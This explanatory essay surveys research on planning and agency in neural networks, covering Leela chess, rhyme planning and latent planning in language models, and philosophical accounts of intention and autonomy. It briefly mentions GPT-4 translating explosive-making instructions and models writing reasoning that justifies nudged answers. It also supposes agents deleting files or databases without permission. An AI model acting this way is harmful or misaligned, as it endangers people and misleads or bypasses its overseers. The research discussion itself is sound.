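Even when Leela looks ahead correctly, it doesn't always play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity after each layer straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

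Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the earlier layers had found the move by luck or by a shallow heuristic. The look-ahead was still working, but something else had more influence on the choice. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large effect, the same component carried information back from it, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. In one puzzle, setting the single number to zero reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

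That something seems to be a preference for safe moves. Most forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. To measure the preference, the researchers calculated for each layer

Σ π(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*), summed over all legal moves *m*,

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to a move and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move changes something like the safety of the player's king. Early and middle layers leaned toward attack, and later ones increasingly toward safety. The researchers then shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It now solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

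This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that every recovered solution came from look-ahead. A less cautious network will find more sacrifices whether or not it has calculated the moves that follow. On a general set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, but failed 129 that it used to get right. The evidence for look-ahead comes from the other experiments.

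The late layers also improve the network's play. In games between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated about 600 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier. A preference for safety helps in most games but hurts when the winning move looks reckless. The training target doesn't explain the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and the search put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the winning move.

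So a network can contain a planning mechanism without acting on its plan. Someone who predicted Leela's moves from its look-ahead alone would be wrong about the forgotten puzzles, and someone who saw only those failures might wrongly conclude that Leela couldn't look ahead. Similarly, a robot at the closed bridge could work out the way round and still stop at the barrier because a later layer strongly favored stopping.

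This also shows that the third of Bush and colleagues' conditions is ambiguous. In a forgotten puzzle, the plan influences the network by making the winning move more likely, but it doesn't determine which move the network ranks highest. If any influence is enough, Leela meets the condition even when it plays the wrong move. If the plan has to determine the move, the network may meet the condition in one position and fail it in the next. The second reading is more useful for predicting behavior, and it means asking whether a particular decision was planned rather than whether the network is a planner.

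With its built-in tree search switched back on, Leela solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time, because the search keeps examining the winning move until the results outweigh the network's initial choice. When the policy network plays alone, nothing corrects that choice after the last layer.

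## Do language models plan ahead without writing the plan down?

A language model, like Leela's policy network, makes each choice in one pass through its layers, with no built-in search. It takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the main stage of training, developers score the model only on how well it predicts the next token of existing text. Working one token at a time doesn't by itself show that a model can't plan.

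But the right next word often depends on words that come later. Someone who says "an" has usually chosen a word that starts with a vowel sound, and a model may predict "an" by first working out the word that follows. The training score applies only to the model's output, so it doesn't rule this out.

There are still reasons to expect this kind of training to discourage planning. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) argues that it forces a model to commit to a token at every step, before it can explore several continuations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) add that if a model fails to predict "an" during training, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that models later trained by reinforcement learning on their own output face more pressure to plan. To find out whether models plan at all,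 researchers have to examine their internal computations.

### A rabbit before the line begins

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the second line has to rhyme with the first. A model could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expecting it to improvise. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

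To find out why the model wrote "rabbit", they trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations with 30 million "features", many of which are active only for one recognizable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to that word. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

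When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green" from another poem at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "green". The same change had no effect at any other token they tried. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, a poem about rain clouds ended "And all the world is wet and green."

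The planned word also influenced the middle of the original line. The "rabbit" features had helped activate features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like".

This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, possibly because the model doesn't always plan or because their features don't cover every word. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

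"Rabbit" is only the end of the line, and nothing in this experiment shows that Haiku had worked out the words between "His" and "rabbit". The Sokoban network, by contrast, had a whole path of future pushes in its memory. Bush and colleagues, who require a sequence of future actions, might therefore not call "rabbit" a plan. It probably counts as one on the better reading of Carlsmith's definition, because the choice of "like" depended on information about where the line could lead.

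In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later repeated the experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", rebuilt the state from the edited description, and pushed the model's activity in that direction. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

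The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The descriptions can also include false claims about the text, so the successful edits are better evidence of a plan than the descriptions are.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea behind the rabbit experiment into a definition. They say a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

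- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, at least two tokens ahead.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to it.

The second condition excludes cases where the model represents a later word in advance but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. But the model would output "is" next whatever the capital was, so representing "Austin" doesn't affect the choice of "is".

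In the main example, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The researchers tested five models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All five got more than 80 per cent of the "a" cases right, which is easy because "a" is the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80 per cent on the "an" cases. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the larger of the middle two did better than the smaller.

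In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it chose the article, and they activated features for saying "an". Removing the "accountant" features, or their equivalents in other sentences, made the model worse at sentences that needed "an" but barely affected those that needed "a". Making these features five times as strong in sentences where models had wrongly chosen "a" greatly improved the results, even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the smaller models seem to have part of the mechanism already.

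Most of the influence of the "accountant" features on "an" passes through intermediate steps. When the researchers strengthened these features but held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. This is evidence against a simple association, in which the features would raise the probability of "an" directly and no planning would be needed. A related task makes it harder to argue that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In that task, the model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to write "is" rather than "are" because the next word will be "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still chose the wrong verb.

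So the 14-billion-parameter model meets both conditions, though only over a distance of two words. This is very near the bottom of Carlsmith's scale of how closely something resembles planning a trip.

Writing couplets requires more planning, but Hanna and Ameisen found little of it. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it typically began the second line with little sign of preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features representing "near the end of a line of poetry" caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

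When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they compared second lines written with and without this change. They removed the last word of each line and had the model complete the line while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under the changed plan had not made that rhyme easier to reach. In a few couplets, the largest model did have a feature for a particular coming word, such as "night", just before it wrote "in the night".

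### Why readable information is not yet a plan

Before these experiments, several researchers had looked for planning by training probes to predict a model's future words. Hanna and Ameisen think this is too weak a test. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, even though the model doesn't need to plan to write them.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that the information probes can read from a model can differ greatly from the information the model uses. They studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the upcoming rhyme word much better from activity at the line break than from activity one token later. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting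 eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

They then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its activity at the line break into a run on the same line ending in "fright" instead, and checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, such swaps at the best layer redirected 63 per cent of rhymes. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, they had little or no effect.

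Copying the activity at the last word of the first line worked well in all but the smallest models. So most models seem to get the rhyme from that word when they use it, even if a probe can also read it at the line break. The rhyme might be readable there only because attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, gathers a lot from the preceding words. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that five attention heads, the separate units of this mechanism, account for most of the transfer to the line break.

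The figure of 63 per cent comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 continuations each, and the rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. It also doesn't show that Gemma chose a word in advance, because even a system that improvises has to use the sound of the first line at some point in order to rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended, so their result is evidence of forward planning but doesn't show whether the rhyme shaped the rest of the line.

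### How small can a planner be?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that even the smallest models plan. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

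To see whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose a word with the new rhyme at a similar rate.

This seems to contradict what Hanna and Ameisen found in couplets, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could look back and find a rhyme even if the preceding words didn't help, which could hide some preparation. Maar and colleagues removed this help, but a model could beat chance on their test with a little preparation just before the last word. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme's influence usually affected word choice only toward the end of the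 line. Small models may therefore plan only the last few words of a line.

The smallest models apparently don't plan the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the rabbit experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one, adding features for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

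In case he had chosen the wrong features, Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on where the original result applies, not as a refutation of it. It also doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, whose method worked in all the models at the last word of the first line but had a pronounced effect at the line break in only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

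Rhymes may also be a poor guide to how far ahead a network could look. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), researchers trained models on problems that require a fixed number of steps of look-ahead in a single pass. The models learned to look further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but they did much worse than small networks in another study. Those networks were trained on a mix of easy and hard problems and looked at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. The main obstacle therefore seems to be discovering such a strategy during training rather than a lack of network capacity.

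### A language model in a maze

Completing a couplet takes one line, but an agent has to choose many actions in a row. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in square grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. It reasoned in writing before each move.

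The researchers compared the model's moves with the shortest routes. It made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, and 79 per cent of the time on the largest, which were 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but in mazes only 67 per cent of its moves were optimal. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for certain directions.

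The model was less robust when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But when there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were toward the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these detours might think the model's goal was to collect keys.

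Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was much less reliable about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid more often than the reconstructed one (87 per cent against 83).

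The researchers also tried to read the next ten moves all at once from the model's activity. Before the model reasoned, a probe got the next move right 42 per cent of the time and the next five all right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for five random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares, but the activity still seems to contain a rough plan. After the model had reasoned, the next move was easier to read (66 per cent), but the map and the later moves were harder.

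None of this shows that the model used the plan or the map. When the researchers copied in activity from grids where the model or the goal was somewhere else, the model's choices changed only if they replaced the activity in all the layers at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map didn't change its choices. So the study hasn't established latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard.

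### How current is the evidence?

The models in these studies are much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and it was a lightweight model even then. Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer, but Anthropic has since built stronger models, and the evidence on its planning comes from a single couplet. The other studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because researchers outside the companies can't examine the internals of the leading models.

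Planning generally improved with size in these experiments, but size isn't the only factor, since Gemma-3-27B used the line break and the larger Llama model didn't. The weak planning of a 14-billion-parameter model doesn't show that the strongest models hardly plan, but no published experiment here measures how far ahead those models plan.

### When does a written plan guide action?

Models can also write their plans down. Maar and colleagues call planning "explicit" if the plan is part of the model's output and "implicit" if it is only in the model's internal activity. A written plan becomes part of the text the model reads before choosing each later token, so the model can carry out a much longer calculation than fits into one pass.

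A model that writes a plan may not use it, and Carlsmith doesn't count merely writing a plan as planning. As with internal plans, the natural test is to change the plan and see whether the model's actions change.

A model's account of its own thinking can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. But when asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Maar and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the hidden choice of an answer shapes the reasoning, although a reader would assume that the reasoning led to the answer.

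Plans in agent software are easier to test because researchers can compare them with a record of actions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The standard instructions gave the agents a four-stage plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. The software didn't enforce this plan, and the four language models followed it to different degrees. For example, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug.

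The agents fixed more bugs when they followed the plan, but that alone could mean that easy bugs make it easier to follow. The stronger evidence comes from changing the instructions:

- Without any plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training and fixed fewer bugs.
- Removing one stage also hurt, even when an agent usually ignored that stage.
- Repeating the plan every five steps made agents follow it more closely and succeed more often.
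- A poor plan did more harm than no plan.

A written plan can therefore influence an agent that doesn't follow it exactly. But people wrote these plans, so the agents were at most carrying out someone else's planning.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that the models wrote themselves. The agents worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench). Each agent declared a plan, then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. The table shows how often one of the three models, Qwen3.6-35B, carried out all the checkable steps of its plan in order.

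| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | WebArena | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 4 | 67% | 62% | 66% | 48% |
| 4–5 | 37% | 32% | 59% | 22% |
| 6–7 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 14% |
| 8–10 | 1% | 9% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Longer plans have more steps to miss, which could explain some of the sharp fall. An agent that never lost track of its plan but carried out each step with a probability of 0.8 would complete 51 per cent of three-step plans and only 11 per cent of ten-step plans. Leaving a plan can also be sensible. If an agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard but sees it on the table, it should skip the cupboard. A low score therefore shows that the declared plan is a poor predictor of what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that the agent isn't planning.

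Oota and colleagues also built software that made the agents follow the structure of their plans. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software bugs. Some of the gain on household tasks probably came instead from carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the most promising result, as the best method for those tasks did. With such software, the plan does guide action, and the planner is arguably the model and the software together, much like Carlsmith's company with an automated chief executive.

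However, the software couldn't make the models choose well. For each task, the models had to pick one of four kinds of plan, such as a fixed list of steps or a set of alternatives to try. On every benchmark, each model would have done better by always using whichever kind worked best there.

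## Does being an agent imply intention, autonomy or experience?

The coding agents in those tests worked on bugs that people had chosen. Calling them agents might suggest that they meant to fix the bugs, that they acted on their own, or even that they experienced something while working. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require any of this. Other definitions require more, so two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent may simply be using different definitions.

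### Intention in the standard theory

Philosophers mostly use "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On their view, something you do is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose you turn on the light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You did one thing, and it was an action because it was intentional under the description "turning on the light", though not under "alerting the burglar". If you had alerted the burglar by sneezing, that would not have been an action, because the sneeze was not intentional under any description.

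The standard theory, which builds on Davidson's work, adds that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from her point of view. For example, you turned on the light because you wanted to see and believed the switch would help. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to loosen his grip to get rid of the man hanging from his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. The slip isn't an action, even though his mental states caused the movement he had in mind.

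This is close to Carlsmith's pattern, in which a planner uses information about consequences to select outcomes it rates highly. The main difference is that the standard theory requires mental states. Under Dennett's intentional stance, a machine can meet this requirement if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts what it does. Realists require it to have internal states with the right contents, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that any artificial system has them. Davidson himself thought that such states require competence in a language, and that only humans therefore have them. Language models have made that argument less effective at separating people from machines.

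Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply Davidson's ideas directly to AI. They define agency as the capacity for actions that are intentional, rational and explainable by the system's mental states. In their model agents, probabilities for the hidden state of the world serve as beliefs, and preferences over what the agents will observe serve as desires. An observer can read both and trace how they led to an action. This makes the definition easy to apply to systems built this way, but a realist could ask why a table of probabilities should count as a belief.

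### Agency without mental states

Bacteria swim toward food and away from poisons, but few people think bacteria have beliefs. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action have difficulty explaining these simpler forms of agency.

Some philosophers go further and say that much of what people do needs no mental representations either. A jazz musician improvising with a band responds to what she hears without first forming a belief about each note. Explaining her playing by thousands of beliefs and desires would be clumsy, and perhaps her skills and the music around her explain it well enough. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it does not require conscious deliberation, and that automatic routines can handle the details of a movement. They add that the musician is usually playing because of a longer-term goal, such as performing the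 concert. Planning next year's tour also seems to require representing the future.

Both sides can be right if there is more than one kind of agency. The standard theory would then describe intentional agency, and bacteria would have a more basic kind.

In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) tries to say where intentional agency begins. She imagines a bee that flies toward nectar whenever it senses some, even with abundant evidence of a barrier it can't get past. The bee acts on information but can't revise it or refrain from acting on it. By contrast, a cat stalking a pigeon gives up when a large dog appears, then lies down in the sun and watches until the dog has moved away. O'Brien's conditions for intentional agency include flexible behavior, rational updating of information, and desires that can motivate the creature or give way to other considerations. The cat plausibly meets these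 conditions, although O'Brien supposes that it can't deliberate or think of the dog as a reason to retreat.

### A definition of intention for machines

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which a system acts without first settling whether the system has a mind. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action also guaranteed to lead to the outcome.

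In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 30, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 70, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

- If the insurance would pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 100. That is at least as good as 70, so he intended to get the money.
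- If the car was going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0. That is worse than 70, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew he would.

In the formal version, an agent follows policy π, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. It intends the outcomes *Y* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed at the values π would have produced],

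where *U* is the agent's utility, and if no smaller set of outcomes would also satisfy this. Without the last condition, Bob would count as intending "the money and the destroyed car" together, because guaranteeing both would also remove his reason for starting the fire. The full definition also limits *Y* to particular circumstances, so an agent doesn't intend an outcome where chance would have produced it anyway.

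We usually don't know a machine's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the character, the agent still headed for the end, so getting the coin was not the reason for its behavior. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

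The two versions agree only if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its behavior only to gain something. For other systems, the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make" it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it changed its behavior once the user said they already knew how. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the subject of the text more obvious.

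An ordinary thermostat probably fails the test, because it turns on the heater in a cold room even when the morning sun is certain to warm the room in ten minutes. An agentic planner would normally pass, since it chooses actions for their predicted outcomes. So agentic planning implies intention in this thin sense, but not the mental states of the standard theory or the commitments that Bratman calls plans.

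### Four meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean at least four things:

- acting without step-by-step instructions,
- starting to act without a prompt,
- setting one's own goals, and
- keeping oneself in existence, as living things do.

A driverless taxi is autonomous in the first sense. The passenger names a destination, and the taxi works out the turns and avoids accidents on its own. It doesn't choose where to go, a company repairs it, and if it waits for a booking, it doesn't start its journeys unprompted. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that most current AI agents resemble the taxi in that people specify their goals, and the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Our map robot is similar, since it picks the streets to reach addresses the firm has chosen.

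In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives more weight to whether a system starts acting without a prompt. He denies ChatGPT even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends it a message, whereas a program that plays a video game keeps acting without further requests. But this difference can be superficial. If an engineer added a timer that sent a chatbot the message "check the inbox" every hour, the chatbot and timer together would start acting unprompted, although nobody would have changed the chatbot or given it goals of its own.

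Setting one's own goals is harder to define, because nobody chooses all their goals. People don't choose to get hungry, for example. *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, gives the example of a hare that sees a fox and tries to escape. The hare didn't have that goal a minute earlier, and its genes don't determine whether it darts left or right. The philosopher James DiFrisco objects in the essay that natural selection explains why organisms pursue goals. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report what is on their minds.

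Like the hare, software can form new short-term goals. A coding agent that discovers a failing test may set itself the goal of fixing it, even though nobody mentioned the test. If forming a sub-goal counts as setting one's own goals, many AI agents do so. A stricter standard would also require a system to choose its final goals, and it isn't clear that the hare does.

Adding chance to a system's design doesn't help make it autonomous. O'Brien imagines a computer whose designer gave it a desire, along with an 80 per cent chance, in a certain state, that the desire will be suppressed. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it isn't clear that the computer is in control either. Dung focuses on learning instead, and counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives and don't behave in fixed ways. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set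 a higher standard for persons, who can also care about which of their desires they act on. For example, a smoker may want not to want a cigarette.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that "autonomous" and "intentional" are more or less interchangeable for actions, because an action on someone else's behalf follows the other person's mental states. This seems wrong. An assistant who books a flight for her boss didn't choose the destination, but she books the flight intentionally and may be completely free to decide how.

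### Agents that keep themselves going

The fourth sense of autonomy comes from theories of life. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for even the simplest agent:

- Individuality: the system must itself create the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: the system must be a source of activity, not just something that outside forces push around.
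- Normativity: the system must regulate its activity according to some norm.

"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines an agent as an autonomous organization that "adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and so helps to sustain itself. A bacterium qualifies because it builds its own membrane, swims, and will die if it does these things badly. Its survival depends on meeting its goals, whereas a thermostat is unharmed if it lets a room get cold.

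The second condition doesn't require the agent to supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird uses the wind, but it acts by adjusting its wings to go where it wants.

The individuality requirement excludes most machines. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a robot's identity depends on its designers and observers, just as someone has to decide that a lamp, a desk and a computer together make up a "workplace". They argue that this can't be true of every agent, because if an observer has to mark out the agent, something must mark out the observer, and so on forever. This seems a good reason to think some individuals must define themselves, but it doesn't show that all agents must, since the regress could end with the human who draws the boundary around the robot.

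In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models. They argue that a model is not the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because it isn't the sustained source of its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" but think it can deeply change how people act.

Their conclusion follows from their definition, but that definition may not suit the delivery firm's question. A map robot would find its way round a closed bridge just as well whether or not it built its own casing. Carlsmith's definition doesn't include self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine that built and sustained itself could meet their conditions.

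### Does an agent have to be conscious?

Barandiaran and Almendros separate actions from mere events by contrasting reaching for a bicycle with being blown into it by the wind. The two cases feel different, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe a sense of direction and intention as central to how we experience agency. But the cases also differ in their causes, so we can tell them apart without mentioning how they feel, and the example doesn't show that a system needs experience to act.

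Another argument is that a reason may be yours only if you can bring it consciously to mind. When you reach for a cup, your brain may predict the effects of many possible elbow movements, yet we don't say that you had a reason for each angle. If this argument is right, a machine that calculates outcomes without being aware of them would never act for reasons of its own.

Dung takes this seriously, but proposes that it may be enough for a system to have beliefs, represent its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them after reflection. These are abilities, so a system could have them even if it feels nothing. He admits this proposal is controversial. Someone who thinks real reflection has to be conscious will say he has only described an imitation of it.

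Dung also has practical reasons for separating agency from consciousness. Consciousness is hard to study, so if agency depended on it, we would be just as unsure which systems are agents. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals or machines that the concept of consciousness doesn't. These are good reasons for choosing a definition, but they don't show that an unconscious system could have every ability on his list. He leaves open that the laws of nature might rule it out.

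Biologists have a similar dispute about much simpler systems. DiFrisco says in the Quanta Magazine essay that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about each other's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, so applying it to all life suggests a hidden self-awareness. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work he criticizes, replies that she means only physical processes that express "neither conscious desire nor intentionality". The two could settle much of their disagreement by using different words, though DiFrisco also doubts that the idea explains anything new.

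People seem to distinguish agency from experience. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research on how we perceive minds, in which the capacity to plan and act was a separate factor from the capacity to feel. This is evidence about our concepts, so it can't tell us whether a particular machine feels anything.

### Can an agent be to blame?

Ward and colleagues list blame among the ideas that depend on intention, but blame doesn't require intention in their sense. Alice can reasonably blame Bob for what happened to her car because he knew what the fire would do. The law has a wider notion, indirect intent, that covers side effects a person was almost certain to cause.

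Intention isn't sufficient for blame either. O'Brien notes that philosophers regularly recognize intentional agents who fall short of full moral responsibility, such as children, sophisticated animals, and adults acting under duress. She contrasts the cat with a hungry child who reaches for an apple but stops when her friend frowns, because she thinks the apple belongs to her friend and taking it would be wrong. Unlike the cat, the child understands that others could criticize her. So if a software agent deletes the wrong files, showing that it intended to delete them would not show that it deserves blame.

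*The Embodied Hijack* defines moral agency as responding to reasons and being accountable, and concludes that conversational language models lack it, although they simulate some of its features. One could reply that a model does respond to reasons when it changes its answer after a good objection. Accountability is harder to find, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to make amends for a mistake it will have no record of in the next conversation.

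Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes capability from authority. An agent may be able to delete a database without permission, and its authority ultimately comes from a person or organization. This is a reason to ask first who authorized the system, even if it chose the action itself.

### Weak, strong and many-sided agency

Computer scientists needed definitions of agents long before language models. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed two in the 1990s. (Their best-known paper on the subject appeared in 1995.) The weak notion covers a computer system with four properties:

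- autonomy, meaning that it runs independently,
- social ability, meaning that it can communicate with people,
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives and responds, and
- pro-activeness, meaning that it pursues goals instead of only reacting.

The strong notion of agency adds human-like capacities such as knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion. Even this notion doesn't clearly require experience, because a program could have a state that works like fear, making it avoid danger, without feeling afraid.

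The weak notion proved more influential. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* still treats its four properties as the cornerstones of artificial agency. Wilson and colleagues think the weak notion leaves out too much of what we recognize as agency in people. This is a fair objection if the aim is to describe people, but a software company may not need a definition that includes obligations and emotions.

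Dung rejects the choice between one weak definition and one strong one, and gives each system a profile on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps to predict the system | It chooses actions by the expected value of their outcomes |
| Autonomy | It starts its own behavior | It also relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in |
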